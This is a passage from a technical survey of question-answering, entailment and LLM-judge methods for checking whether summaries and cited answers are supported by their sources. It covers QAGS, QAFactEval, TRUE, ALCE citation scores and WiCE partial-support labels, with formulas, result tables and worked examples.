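Here p(Q | Y) is the probability of asking question Q after reading the summary Y. The dis­tributions p(A | Q, X) and p(A | Q, Y) give the probability of each answer A given the source X and the summary Y, respectively, and D measures how similar they are. The expectation E is the average over all possible questions, weighted by their probability. Nobody can compute that average, so QAGS generates 100 candidate questions, keeps the 20 most probable that pass the filter, and compares only the best answer from each text.

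Most later pipelines drop the second answer and compare the source's answer directly with the phrase that prompted the question. Kamoi, Goyal and Durrett (2022), in *Shortcomings of Question Answering Based Factuality Frameworks for Error Localization*, write the score of a summary S against a document D as

y(S) = (1/n) × Σᵢ sim( A(qᵢ, D), aᵢ ),

where a₁ to aₙ are the selected phrases, or spans, qᵢ is the question written for span aᵢ, A(qᵢ, D) is the answer found in the document, and sim is the similarity of the two answers. Each term of the sum is also a score for one span, which is why such a checker seems able to show where an error is.

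### How well QAGS matched human judgement

Wang, Cho and Lewis tested QAGS on 235 summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles and 239 summaries of BBC articles. Three crowdworkers judged every sentence, and the human score of a summary was the share of its sentences that a majority of the workers found consistent with the article. On the CNN and Daily Mail summaries, QAGS had a correlation of 54.5 with the human scores, where 100 would be perfect. The next best automatic measure, BLEU-1, reached 29.7, and ROUGE-2, which compares word pairs, reached 17.7.

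On the BBC summaries, QAGS reached only 17.5 and the best ROUGE score was 13.2, but with so few summaries the gap could easily be chance. Crowdworkers also agreed less about these summaries. They found the task so hard at first that Wang, Cho and Lewis restored each article's opening sentence, which had been removed to serve as the reference summary.

QAGS did not clearly beat entailment classifiers. On 373 sentence pairs from Falke and colleagues, each with one correct and one faulty sentence, it ranked the correct one higher 72.1% of the time. A BERT entailment classifier scored 64.1%, but FactCC scored 70.0%, a difference of only about eight pairs from QAGS.

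The correlation on CNN and Daily Mail summaries rose with the number of questions, from 41.6 with five to 54.5 with 20 and 57.9 with 50. A better question-answering model did not improve it. The version of BERT that did best on a standard question-answering test gave a correlation of 51.4, while the weakest version gave 55.2.

That is surprising, because wrong answers were the most common fault when Wang, Cho and Lewis inspected 400 questions about BBC summaries. The model answered 32.5% of them wrongly from the article, but only 1.75% wrongly from the summary, which is a single sentence. In another 8% of cases, both answers were right but had too few words in common. For example, when asked "Where were the birds found?" about a summary on mummified ibises, the model answered "six separate catacombs" from the article and "ancient Egypt" from the summary. These answers share no words, so they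 score 0.

A further 8.25% of the questions made sense but had no answer in the article, usually because the summary contained a made-up fact and the question generator had included it in the question. These questions were a serious problem for locating errors.

### FEQA and QuestEval

*FEQA* (Durmus, He and Diab, 2020) uses a similar pipeline. Its question generator learned from pairs of statements and questions. Given "Sally was born in 1958" with the year marked, it should produce "When was Sally born?" The question keeps nearly everything in the statement except the answer. FEQA then compares the answer found in the source with the marked phrase, again by word overlap.

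Durmus and colleagues tested FEQA on single sentences and left out any that a summariser had copied whole from the article, since these are nearly always grounded. FEQA's correlation with human judgement was 32.0 on 748 CNN and Daily Mail sentences and 26.3 on 286 BBC sentences. The best measure of word overlap with the article reached 13.3 on the first set and had no significant correlation on the second. ESIM, the entailment classifier that had failed in Falke and colleagues' reranking experiment, had no significant correlation on either set. FEQA's 32.0 cannot be compared with QAGS's 54.5, because leaving out the copied sentences made FEQA's test harder.

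FEQA had the same trouble with paraphrase. In a sample of 100 questions, word overlap penalised 16 correct answers because their wording differed from the summary's. One pair was "Donald Trump" and "the President of the United States Donald Trump". Leaving out "the", the overlap is 0.50, the same as for "Usman Khan" and "Faisal Khan", so no threshold can accept the first pair and reject the second.

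Scialom, Dray and colleagues (2021), in *QuestEval*, combined questions drawn from the summary with questions drawn from the source. They call the score from the summary's questions precision, because it measures how much of the summary the source supports. It is the mean word overlap between the source's answers and the summary's phrases, as in FEQA. The score from the source's questions is recall, which measures how much of the important content reached the summary:

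recall = Σ W(q, D) × (1 − P(unanswerable | S, q)) / Σ W(q, D).

The sums run over the questions q written from the source D. P is the question-answering model's probability that the summary S does not answer q, and W is the probability that q is important. A separate model learned to estimate W from existing summaries, treating a question as important if the human-written summary of the same article answered it. The final QuestEval score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

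Recall ignores the wording of the answer, so "ACL" gets full credit where the source has "Association for Computational Linguistics". But it also gives credit for wrong answers, because a summary only has to answer the question. In one example, a guard slipped during a ceremony at Buckingham Palace, and the question is where the ceremony took place. A summary that says it was at St James's Palace still counts towards recall.

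Scialom and colleagues compared the scores with expert ratings of consistency, which is close to grounding, and relevance, which is about choosing the important content. These are the correlations on a set of CNN and Daily Mail summaries:

| Questions drawn from | Consistency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|
| The summary (precision) | 46.5 | 22.2 |
| The source (recall) | 30.5 | 37.6 |
| Both | 42.0 | 39.2 |

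The questions from the source make the score worse as a grounding check. This fits the definition of grounding, since a summary can omit an important fact and still be grounded. QuestEval's precision score alone also did far better than QAGS on the same summaries, on which Scialom and colleagues' own version of QAGS reached 20.4.

### QAFactEval: which parts of the pipeline matter

These pipelines differed in almost every component, and their developers tested them on different data, so nobody could tell which choices mattered. In *QAFactEval*, Fabbri, Wu and colleagues (2021) found the best combination of components, then changed one component at a time and measured balanced accuracy on the validation data of the SummaC benchmark. The best combination scored 77.5%. The table shows the weakest alternative they tried for each component.

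| Component | Choice in QAFactEval | Weakest alternative | Score with the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phrases to ask about | Noun phrases | Names only | 66.4 |
| Question generator | BART, trained to turn statements into questions | T5, trained on questions about Wikipedia | 67.0 |
| Question-answering model | Electra-large | UnifiedQA-base | 75.7 |
| Answer comparison | LERC, a trained model | Exact match | 68.4 |
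| Unanswerable questions | Filter them and penalise them | Neither | 67.4 |

Each figure rests on a fifth of the validation data, so differences of a point or two mean little. But the pattern agrees with QAGS, since the choice of question-answering model hardly matters. (Fabbri and colleagues used the same model throughout to decide whether a question was answerable, so this row compares only the answers themselves.)

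QAFactEval identifies question generation and answerability as the most important parts. Asking only about names and requiring exact matches reduced performance just as much, but earlier pipelines had already avoided both. QuestEval, however, used the weak question generator. The strong one follows FEQA's method.

The strong generator produces longer questions, about 17 tokens instead of 10, which reuse more of the summary's wording and can be clumsy. One summary reported that the pundit Paul Merson was unhappy about Andros Townsend's call-up to the England squad. The strong generator produced the question "What is Paul Merson not happy with to the England squad last week?", and the question-answering model returned "Townsend's call-up", which scored 1.00. Another generator's question was the more natural "What is Paul Merson not happy with?", and the model returned "he shouldn't have been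 in the squad", which scored only 0.30 although the summary was right. The extra words in the first question helped the model find the matching passage.

QAFactEval discards a question if the summary does not answer it, which removes badly formed questions. It also gives a score of 0 to any question that the article does not answer. Without this penalty, the question-answering model has to return its most likely answer, and it may pick out the right phrase from an unrelated part of the article. A false claim would then pass because its words occur somewhere in the source. However, the penalty can also give a correct claim a score of 0 if the model wrongly classifies the question as unanswerable. This happened with a summary saying that a band would perform two shows. The model classified "Who will perform two shows?" as unanswerable, although the article contained the answer, so the claim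 scored 0 instead of the 0.80 that the model's most likely answer would have scored.

Fabbri and colleagues also tried leaving out the comparison, so that a phrase passed if the article gave any answer to the question. That version scored 73.3%, only about four points below the full pipeline. Most of the pipeline's score therefore comes from checking whether the source can answer a long question that contains most of the claim, which is close to checking whether the source entails the claim.

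On the test data, QAFactEval scored 77.8% and QuestEval 68.2%. Fabbri and colleagues describe this difference of 9.6 percentage points as a 14% average improvement over earlier question-answering checkers, which is a relative figure. The best entailment classifier in their comparison scored 75.7%, and the histogram version of SummaC 74.3%. These scores differ from those that Laban and colleagues reported, partly because Fabbri and colleagues relabelled some Polytope summaries whose only fault was leaving out or adding content.

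They then combined the two methods. A small network turns QAFactEval's answer scores into a histogram, as SummaC does with its entailment scores, and learns how much weight to give each method. Trained on FactCC's artificial errors, the combination scored 78.3%, half a point above QAFactEval alone. Trained separately on each dataset's human labels, it scored 79.5%. Training either method alone on those labels did not help, which suggests that the two make partly different mistakes. Pooling the labels from all six datasets did not help either, so the right weights seem to depend on the dataset. For a new kind of text without labelled examples, the gain will probably be closer to half a point.

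### Whether the answers show where the error is

The developers of these pipelines presented the questions and answers as an explanation of the score. Wang, Cho and Lewis wrote that the questions and answers indicate which words of a summary are inconsistent and why, and other researchers used question answering to correct summaries automatically. In 2022, Kamoi and colleagues were the first to measure how often the checkers flag the right words.

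They used two datasets of summaries in which people had marked the individual words that the source does not support. Goyal and Durrett's dataset has summaries of BBC articles, and CLIFF covers articles from the BBC, CNN and the Daily Mail. They used half of each dataset to choose thresholds, which left 346 summaries for testing. They tested QAFactEval and the precision half of QuestEval on whole summaries and on individual names and noun phrases, counting a phrase as wrong if it contained at least one unsupported word.

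For comparison, they used both Goyal and Durrett's classifier of grammatical links between words and a trivial exact-match baseline. The baseline flags any noun, name, number, adjective or pronoun in the summary that does not occur in the source.

On whole summaries, the question-answering checkers were better than these two on Goyal and Durrett's data, about equal on the CNN and Daily Mail part of CLIFF, and worse on its BBC part. On individual phrases, the exact-match baseline beat the question-answering checkers on all three datasets. The table gives F1 scores for finding the wrong phrases. F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of flagged phrases that are wrong and the share of wrong phrases that are flagged. The scores cover only phrases for which both pipelines produced a usable question, which favours the pipelines.

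| Checker | Goyal and Durrett (BBC) | CLIFF (CNN and Daily Mail) | CLIFF (BBC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.64 |
| Grammatical links | 0.32 | 0.20 | 0.78 |
| QuestEval | 0.19 | 0.06 | 0.45 |
| QAFactEval | 0.21 | 0.13 | 0.49 |

The scores in the middle column are all low, partly because under 2% of the phrases in those summaries are wrong. The first two columns each cover only around 40 wrong phrases. Even so, five of the six differences between a question-answering checker and exact match are statistically significant.

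Kamoi and colleagues traced much of the failure to the questions. One summary contained the correct phrase "matchbox labels" and the unsupported phrase "for the past 15 years". To test "matchbox labels", the pipeline generated the question "What have I been collecting for 15 years?", which repeats the unsupported claim. The article did not mention anyone collecting anything for 15 years, so a good question-answering model should mark the question unanswerable. The pipeline then scores "matchbox labels" as wrong, and a better question-answering model would make this outcome more likely.

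Inherited errors do little harm to the verdict on a whole summary because they occur only in summaries that contain a mistake, where wrongly flagging a correct phrase lowers a score that should be low anyway. This explains how QAFactEval could judge summaries well while explaining its verdicts poorly. The long questions that raised its accuracy are also the most likely to inherit errors. In the faulty BBC summaries of CLIFF, 93% of QAFactEval's questions contained information that was not in the source, compared with 45% of QuestEval's shorter questions.

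The effect on correct phrases was often large. In the CNN and Daily Mail summaries, QAFactEval accepted 93% of correct phrases when the question had inherited no error, but 65% when it had inherited an addition. Inherited errors cannot fully explain why correct phrases were rejected, because on Goyal and Durrett's summaries QAFactEval accepted only 29% of them even when the question had inherited no error, and QuestEval only 16%.

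The questions don't cover every error. About a quarter of the unsupported words in the two datasets are outside the names and noun phrases that the questions ask about, and most of these words are prepositions and verbs. If a summary claims that a storm forced a theme park to close when the source only mentions flooding there, no question checks the word "forced". QAFactEval's filter also removes about 30% of the phrases it selects, so errors in those phrases go unnoticed.

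Shorter questions repeat fewer of the summary's errors, but they can be too vague. In one example, a summary correctly reported heavy rain in Cambridgeshire. The question "Where was there heavy rain?" has only one possible answer in the summary, but the article also reported heavy rain in Norfolk and Lincolnshire. If a model answers with those two counties, it is correct, but the pipeline marks "Cambridgeshire" as wrong. The best question length depends on which parts of the summary are false, which is unknown before the check.

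Kamoi and colleagues tested whether better questions would help by writing 2,186 of their own for 150 CLIFF summaries. For each phrase, they wrote the shortest question that identified it within the summary, the longest reasonable one, and usually some in between. For "a new hospital" in a sentence about plans for Somerset, the shortest was "What does the plan propose to build?", and the longest also mentioned a £3m boost from the government. QAFactEval located errors about as badly with these questions as with its automatic ones, whether they were short, long or intermediate.

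Performance improved only when Kamoi and colleagues used the human labels to choose the question that gave the best result for each phrase. They take this as a sign that most phrases have a question of suitable length. That is weak evidence, because using the labels to pick the best of several results raises the score in any case. The main finding is that the checker could not find the errors even when people wrote the questions carefully.

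Kamoi and colleagues concluded that developers should prefer entailment to question answering. A long question and its answer together contain almost everything in the sentence, so checking them is a weak form of entailment with an extra comparison step that can go wrong. QAFactEval scored 73.3% without the comparison step, which supports that reading. It also lost its lead in accuracy when AlignScore matched it on news summaries and clearly beat it in other domains.

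### What remains of question answering

*Localizing Factual Inconsistencies in Attributable Text Generation* (Cattan, Roit and colleagues, 2024) describes a method intended to keep questions from inheriting errors from the sentence being checked. The method splits the sentence into question-answer pairs that each express a single relation between an event and one participant or circumstance, with "someone" or "something" in place of everything else.

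In one example, a summary mentions a man "who died of measles", but the source says that tests had not established the cause of death. The older Q² pipeline tested the phrase "a man" by asking "Who died of measles?", and so wrongly rejected it. The new method produces "Who died? A man", which the source supports, and "How someone died? from measles", which it does not. An entailment classifier or an LLM judge decides whether the source supports each question-answer pair, so the method doesn't need to answer the questions or compare answers.

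GPT-4o's balanced accuracy was between 75.7% and 82.4% on question-answer pairs from news summaries, biographies and search-engine answers. The question form seemed to help, since a smaller judge's accuracy fell by three to six points when Cattan and colleagues turned the pairs into plain statements. They suggest that words such as "who" and "where" make the relation clearer. The small language model that rewrote the pairs may also have introduced mistakes.

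Peisakhovsky, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) point out in *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* that even these question-answer pairs can be vague about the error. The pair "When was someone investigated? Following Amazon's record number of sales" could be unsupported because the company, the record or the order of events is wrong. They asked language models to read the source and the summary together and describe each error in a sentence. The best of four models from 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reached an F1 of 0.67 when it reasoned before answering. Averaged over the four models, this approach reached 0.60, compared with 0.55 for a pipeline that first split the summary into small facts.

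The errors the models missed most often were true statements that were not in the source. In a follow-up test of GPT-4o, annotators replaced such statements with false ones of the same kind, and the model caught 88% of the false ones. It had apparently accepted the true statements because they matched information from its training, although the instructions were to check only against the source.

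Others have rebuilt the older pipeline with general language models. *Consistency Evaluation of News Article Summaries* (2025) describes one in which GPT-3.5 writes and answers the questions. As a useful control, the paper counts how often the model's answer from the summary matches the answer it wrote with the question, since any mismatch is the checker's own mistake.

*LongSumEval* (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to documents of up to 27,000 words. A language model writes four to ten questions about the summary, including "how" and "why" questions that go beyond names, and answers them from the document. When an answer from the document differs from the summary's, the question and both answers go back to the summariser as instructions for revision. This raised consistency scores by up to 47% for summaries that were poor to begin with. The questions still come from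 the summary, so they can inherit its errors, and the summariser may then be told to correct a phrase that was right.

Question answering is also still used in specialised settings. *PlainQAFact* (2025) checks medical summaries for lay readers, and adds retrieval because these summaries often contain explanations that the original text lacks. *QFS-Composer* (2026) uses QAGS and QuestEval to evaluate summaries in languages with few resources.

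Hobbs and Hinson list QAFactEval with the earlier generation of general-purpose checkers. Their own engine also uses questions to check each part of a claim, but these questions have a fixed set of answers, so the engine never has to extract a phrase from the source or determine whether two phrases mean the same thing.

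## TRUE: the two methods compared, and entailment as a citation checker

Two papers from late 2021 tested checkers on the same six datasets of summaries and came to opposite conclusions about whether entailment or question answering works better. Laban and colleagues found that SummaC, an entailment checker, scored five points higher than QuestEval, which uses question answering. In Fabbri and colleagues' tests, the question-answering checker QAFactEval beat SummaC by 3.5 points.

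Both results can be right, because the papers compared different checkers, and each team tuned its own but ran the others largely as published. Laban and colleagues tried several entailment classifiers but used the default models and settings for the question-answering checkers. Fabbri and colleagues chose QAFactEval's components on the benchmark's validation data but kept SummaC's original settings, which they considered fair because those settings came from work on the same benchmark.

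The labels and the test runs differed too. On the Polytope dataset, QuestEval beat SummaC 70.3% to 62.7% in the first paper, but SummaC won 76.0% to 73.1% in the second, which used corrected labels. FactCC's mean score rose from 62.8% to 70.4% between the two papers, a bigger change than the gap either team reported between the two methods. QAFactEval's lead over SummaC came mostly from one dataset, CoGenSumm, where it was 14 points ahead. Its average lead on the other five was 1.4 points.

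### Eleven datasets and one measure

*TRUE* compared twelve checkers on eleven datasets with human labels. Five contain news summaries, three contain chatbot replies, two come from fact verification, and one, PAWS, contains paraphrases. PAWS is hard for any checker that relies on shared words, because its supported and unsupported pairs have almost the same word overlap (0.938 and 0.934). In one pair, the source describes Tommy Lee producing the tracks and Michael Beinhorn playing drums, and the other sentence swaps their roles.

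Earlier studies often tested whether a checker's average scores ranked text generators in the same order as human judges did. A checker can do that well and still be wrong about many individual texts, so *TRUE* measured the area under the ROC curve (AUC) instead. The curve plots the share of unsupported texts a checker catches against the share of supported texts it wrongly flags, at every possible threshold.

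Suppose a checker gives three supported texts scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two unsupported texts scores of 0.5 and 0.1. If each supported text is paired with each unsupported one, the AUC is the share of pairs in which the supported text scores higher. Here that is five out of six, or 83%. Researchers can use the AUC to compare checkers without choosing a threshold, but anyone who uses a checker still has to choose a threshold, and the AUC does not show where it should be.

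### The three best checkers

Two of the three checkers with the highest average scores were the best-sentence version of SummaC and a plain entailment classifier built on T5, a Google language model with 11 billion parameters, about thirty times as many as the larger BERT-type models. The classifier was trained on Adversarial NLI, a dataset of examples that people wrote to fool existing classifiers. It takes the whole source as the premise and the whole generated text as the hypothesis.

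The third was the question-answering pipeline that Honovich, Choshen and colleagues (2021), in *Q²*, had built for chatbots. It works like QAGS except in how it compares the two answers:

1. If the answers match exactly, the question scores 1.
2. If the source has no answer, the question scores 0.
3. Otherwise, an entailment classifier receives the question with the source's answer as the premise, and the question with the generated text's answer as the hypothesis. Entailment scores 1 and contradiction scores 0.
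4. If the classifier returns neutral, the score is the word overlap between the answers.

For the question "Where were the Red Hot Chili Peppers formed?", the source might give "Los Angeles" and the chatbot "LA". Word overlap would score this pair 0, but a classifier given the question can recognise the two as the same place. The pipeline also drops questions about "I", "you", "my" or "your", since a chatbot's opinions need no source. If no usable question remains, it runs the entailment classifier on the whole reply.

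Q² judged 77.3% of replies from two chatbots correctly. It judged 73.1% correctly when word overlap replaced the entailment step, and the entailment classifier alone judged 65.3% correctly. Honovich and colleagues used a threshold of 0.5 without tuning it, so all three methods might do better with a different one. *TRUE* rebuilt Q² with the 11-billion-parameter T5 in every step.

The table gives AUC as a percentage. The figures for each task are averages of the published scores.

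| Task | T5 entailment | SummaC, best sentence | Q² | Average of the three checkers' scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries (5 datasets) | 82.7 | 80.2 | 77.9 | 84.6 |
| Dialogue (3) | 77.7 | 81.2 | 82.2 | 86.5 |
| Paraphrase (1) | 86.4 | 88.2 | 89.7 | 91.2 |
| **All nine** | **81.5** | **81.4** | **80.7** | **86.0** |

The table omits the two fact-verification datasets because SummaC's classifier had trained on one of them, which includes examples from the other. On those two datasets, T5 entailment averaged 90.8% and Q² averaged 84.9%. On the nine datasets in the table, the histogram version of SummaC averaged 80.0%, and CTC, a classifier that learned to spot made-up words, averaged 79.4%. None of the other checkers averaged more than 72.2%, including QuestEval at 71.4% and FactCC at 66.7%.

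The three score nearly the same overall, but T5 entailment is almost five points ahead of Q² on summaries, and Q² is more than four points ahead on dialogue. Part of the dialogue lead comes from a dataset that the developers of Q² labelled. The order also changes with the choice of datasets, so the dispute of 2021 had no general answer. On the four datasets that have separate test data and were not used to train SummaC, SummaC scored 86.2%, Q² 85.2% and T5 entailment 83.8%, but only one of those four contains summaries.

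Size helped, since T5 entailment fell to 76.8% with a smaller version of T5. But SummaC did as well with a much smaller classifier.

### What combining them gained, and what all three missed

Averaging the three scores for each text raised the AUC by 4.5 points over the best single checker. *TRUE* presents this as evidence that entailment and question answering complement each other, but its results for pairs suggest that this explains only part of the gain. Averaging the two entailment checkers gave 83.8%, and averaging Q² with either of them gave 84.7% or 84.9%. Most of the gain from a second checker therefore came from averaging any two, and about a point came from mixing the methods.

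The researchers then read 80 examples where all three checkers disagreed with the human label. In 35 of them, the checkers were right and the label was wrong. A random sample of 100 examples contained ten wrong labels. A checker that made no errors would therefore score below 100% on these datasets.

Some of the real errors were subtle. One article reported that French police had interviewed François Fillon and his wife over claims that she "was paid for fake work", but the summary said the claims were that she "worked illegally". Most of Q²'s questions about this summary had the same answer in both texts, so the average score stayed high. In another case, the source called "philately" the English version of a French word, and all three checkers accepted the claim that "philately" is a French word.

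Personal remarks caused the opposite mistake. A chatbot wrote that it had never heard of stamps but knew that philately was the study of them. The source supported the definition, but checkers rejected the reply, probably because of the personal remark.

All three also did worse on sources longer than 200 tokens. Length may not be the only cause, because the long sources in this collection are nearly all news articles, while the dialogue sources average about 25 tokens.

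### Entailment as a citation checker

A chatbot that cites its sources needs the same check, with the cited passage as the source. Automatic attribution scoring, known as AutoAIS, uses an entailment classifier to approximate the ratings people would give under the standard of Rashkin and colleagues. *RARR* (2022), an early paper to use it, reported that its scores had a correlation of 0.74 with human judgements and that it had some tendency to accept unsupported sentences.

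Bohnet, Tran and colleagues (2022), in *Attributed Question Answering*, tested the classifier on systems that answer a question and cite one Wikipedia paragraph as support. For example, when asked for the order of Netflix's Marvel shows, a system listed six series and cited a paragraph with their dates. The classifier takes the paragraph as the premise and the question with its answer as the hypothesis, and an entailment probability of at least 0.5 counts as support.

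Researchers usually call this classifier the TRUE model, but it is not the one in the table above. Both are 11-billion-parameter T5 models, but this one was trained on a mixture of six other datasets. Three of those are among the eleven in *TRUE*, so the scores published there do not apply to it.

Across systems, the share of answers that AutoAIS accepted had a correlation of 0.96 with the share that human raters accepted, compared with 0.45 for exact matching against reference answers. AutoAIS agreed with the raters much less on individual questions, and Bohnet and colleagues warn against relying on single scores. Wrong acceptances and wrong rejections can cancel out over a thousand questions, but they did not fully do so for the weaker systems. AutoAIS accepted 41.9% of one such system's answers, while the raters accepted 48.6%.

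### Citation recall and precision

Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, extended this to longer answers in which each sentence can cite several passages. Their benchmark, ALCE, uses the same classifier for two measures. Write φ(P, s) = 1 if the classifier finds that the text P entails the sentence s, and 0 if not. For a sentence s that cites a set of passages C:

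- **Citation recall** is 1 if C is not empty and φ(C, s) = 1, with all the cited passages joined into one premise. Otherwise it is 0.
- **Citation precision** is worked out for each passage c in C. It is 0 if the sentence's recall is 0. It is also 0 if c is irrelevant, which means that φ(c, s) = 0 and φ(C without c, s) = 1. Otherwise it is 1.

Recall is averaged over the sentences of an answer and precision over its citations.

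Suppose the sentence "Harrison was 25 when *Wonderwall Music* came out" cites passage A, which gives his date of birth and the album's release date, and passage B, which describes only the album's cover. Together they support the sentence, so recall is 1. A supports the sentence alone, so A's precision is 1. B does not support it alone, and A still supports it when B is removed, so B is irrelevant and scores 0. The mean precision is 0.5. The table adds two other cases, assuming the classifier makes no mistakes.

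| Passage A | Passage B | Recall | Precision of A | Precision of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both dates | The album's cover | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Date of birth | Release date | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Both dates | Date of birth | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In the middle row, the sentence needs both passages for support, so both count. Joining the passages lets the classifier combine evidence that SummaC would process one sentence at a time. The last row shows a fault that Gao and colleagues acknowledge. Passage B supports part of the sentence, and their human annotators would have accepted it, but the classifier has no label for partial support.

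This fault shows in the comparison with human labels. The automatic verdict matched them for 85.1% of sentences on recall and 77.6% of citations on precision. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.698 for recall and 0.525 for precision. The annotators accepted about a third of the citations that the classifier marked as irrelevant.

The scores are also easy to inflate. Answers that copy the first two sentences of the top search result and cite it get 98.7% on both measures, but contain fewer than half as many of the expected facts as ChatGPT's answers. ALCE therefore scores correctness separately.

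A related problem is that using the classifier to select answers inflates its scores for them. For ordinary ChatGPT answers to one set of questions, automatic recall was 75.3% and human recall was 74.7%. When Gao and colleagues sampled four answers per question and kept the one with the best automatic recall, automatic recall rose to 83.9%, but human recall rose only to 79.3%, about half the gain. Bohnet and colleagues saw the same effect when AutoAIS chose the passages, and did not report AutoAIS scores for those systems.

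### What citation evaluators use now

The TRUE model remained a common choice into 2024, when *Attribute First, then Generate* found that it matched human labels better than its successor, TrueTeacher. Since then, most evaluators have switched to LLM judges, which are general language models prompted to assess citations.

Xu, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *CiteEval*, argue that entailment against the cited passages is the wrong test for some sentences. They found that 13% of sentences did not draw on the retrieved passages at all. Some repeated the user's question, and others drew a conclusion from earlier sentences, such as the calories left in an Oreo without its filling. Their judge sets such sentences aside, then rates the remaining citations with all the retrieved passages in view, so it can detect when a better source was available. Its ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.731,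 compared with 0.607 for GPT-4o judging recall and 0.409 for the TRUE model. But the human ratings also covered credibility and redundancy, so part of this gap reflects qualities that an entailment classifier is not meant to measure.

Even when they judge only support, model judges and people often disagree. In *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o and human assessors label 6,742 sentences as having full, partial or no support. The two gave the same label 56% of the time. GPT-4o found no support in 18% of cases and the assessors in 35%. But another person who reviewed 537 pairs agreed more with GPT-4o (kappa 0.27) than with the original assessors (0.07). As in *TRUE*, some of the checker's apparent errors may be errors in the human labels.

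Research agents search the web and write reports that cite what they find, so a citation may also lead to a dead or unrelated page. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) fetch each cited page and score separately whether the link works, whether the page is relevant and whether it supports the claim. For the strongest models, over 94% of links worked and over 80% of pages were relevant, but the pages supported only 39% to 77% of the claims.

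*Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (Leung, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) compared eight LLM judges on 624 claims with citations, many with planted errors. One claim called the Taylor series a finite sum and cited a calculus textbook that defines it as infinite, so the page was relevant but did not support the claim. Kappa for factual support ranged from 0.58 to 0.70, and the judges' scores were too close to separate statistically, although the most expensive judge cost about fifty times as much as the cheapest. These values cannot be compared directly with ALCE's 0.698 because the planted errors make the test different. The labels also started as verdicts from six LLMs, including two of the judges tested, and a person then reviewed them.

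Judges with similar overall scores differed in how often they accepted bad citations. Judges seem to be too lenient more often than too strict. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), an LLM judge and human researchers agreed on 69% of claims, and in 85% of the disagreements the judge had accepted a claim that the researchers did not consider fully supported.

A majority vote among judges may not solve this. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) argues that each judge applies its own threshold for support, and that voting doesn't show which threshold is right. Averaging improved AUC in *TRUE*, but AUC measures only whether supported texts score higher than unsupported ones, so setting the threshold still requires human labels.

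## WiCE: claims that the source supports only in part

ALCE's citation scores go wrong when a passage supports only part of a sentence, because the classifier behind them outputs only yes or no. Such sentences are common. According to one Wikipedia sentence, Montreal's 747 shuttle bus replaced the "Aerobus", which Groupe La Québécoise had privately operated. The cited news article describes the 747 as the replacement for "La Québécoise's Aérobus shuttle service". That confirms the replacement and the operator, but annotators found no support for the words "privately" and "Groupe".

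A strict grounding check has to reject this sentence, just as it would reject one with no support at all. An editor needs to tell the two apart, because the first may need only two words removed and the second needs a new source. The NLI labels don't help, since both would usually count as neutral.

Kamoi, Goyal and colleagues (2023) added a third label for claims that the source supports only in part. Their dataset, WiCE, pairs Wikipedia sentences with the web pages they cite. Three of the four researchers had also run the 2022 test in which question-answering checkers were poor at locating errors.

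### Labelling the parts of a sentence

They built the dataset in four steps:

1. Take a Wikipedia sentence that ends with a citation, and fetch the cited page or pages.
2. Ask GPT-3.5 to split the sentence into subclaims, with six worked examples in the prompt. The bus sentence becomes "The STM 747 Shuttle Bus replaced the 'Aerobus'" and "The 'Aerobus' was privately operated by Groupe La Québécoise". (STM is Montreal's transit agency.)
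3. Have crowdworkers label each subclaim as supported, partially supported or not supported. They also mark the source sentences that give the support and the words that lack it.
4. Combine the labels. If all the subclaims are supported, so is the claim, and if none has any support, the claim is not supported. Any other mixture makes it partially supported.

The first bus subclaim is supported and the second is partially supported, so the whole sentence is partially supported.

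WiCE has 1,967 claims, and the cited text for each averages about 120 sentences. The paper gives an average of 3.0 subclaims per claim, though its published counts work out at 2.7. These are the shares of each label in the validation data, in per cent:

| | Supported | Partially supported | Not supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subclaims | 55.8 | 18.2 | 25.9 |
| Claims | 33.0 | 54.7 | 12.3 |

Fewer claims than subclaims are supported because one part without full support is enough to lower a claim's label. A neutral label would merge the last two columns, which together hold 67% of the claims, although about four in five of those have some support. In a partially supported subclaim, only about a quarter of the words are unsupported.

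These shares do not describe Wikipedia as a whole. Kamoi and colleagues left out sentences that GPT-3.5 either could not split or split into more than six parts. They then ran an older entailment classifier and dropped every sentence for which it labeled all the subclaims as supported. This filter removed 45% of the remaining sentences, so many easy, fully supported claims are missing.

The "partially supported" label is also vague. A subclaim gets this label unless the annotator marks every word as unsupported, so a matching name could be enough. Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Minimal Evidence Group Identification for Claim Verification*, point out that WiCE never clearly defines partial support, and they found it the hardest label for language models to predict.

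Li and colleagues also call a source sentence partially supporting if it supports a claim only together with others. Their method labels each source sentence on its own, then joins the partially supporting ones into larger groups until a group fully supports the claim. On 528 supported subclaims from WiCE, 64% of the groups it proposed exactly matched one that an annotator had chosen, compared with 46% when the same language model picked the sentences directly. Li and colleagues consider the method too slow for production use because the number of possible groups grows quickly.

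### From subclaim scores to one verdict

The labelling rule works for human labels, but an entailment classifier returns a score for each subclaim, and a checker has to turn these into one verdict. For scores p₁ to pₙ, four common rules are:

- **Mean:** (p₁ + … + pₙ) / n.
- **Harmonic mean:** n / (1/p₁ + … + 1/pₙ), which a single low score pulls down sharply.
- **Minimum:** the lowest score.
- **Strict conjunction:** judge each subclaim separately and accept the claim only if every subclaim passes.

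Kamoi and colleagues illustrate the harmonic mean with a sentence about the Statue of Liberty. Its subclaims are that a broken shackle and chain lay at her feet, that she walks forward, and that this commemorates the abolition of slavery. Their scores are 0.80, 0.10 and 0.80. The table adds an invented claim whose weak part is less clear-cut.

| Rule | Accepts the claim if | Statue (0.80, 0.10, 0.80) | Invented claim (0.95, 0.45, 0.95) |
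|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | the mean is at least 0.5 | 0.57, accept | 0.78, accept |
| Harmonic mean | it is at least 0.5 | 0.24, reject | 0.69, accept |
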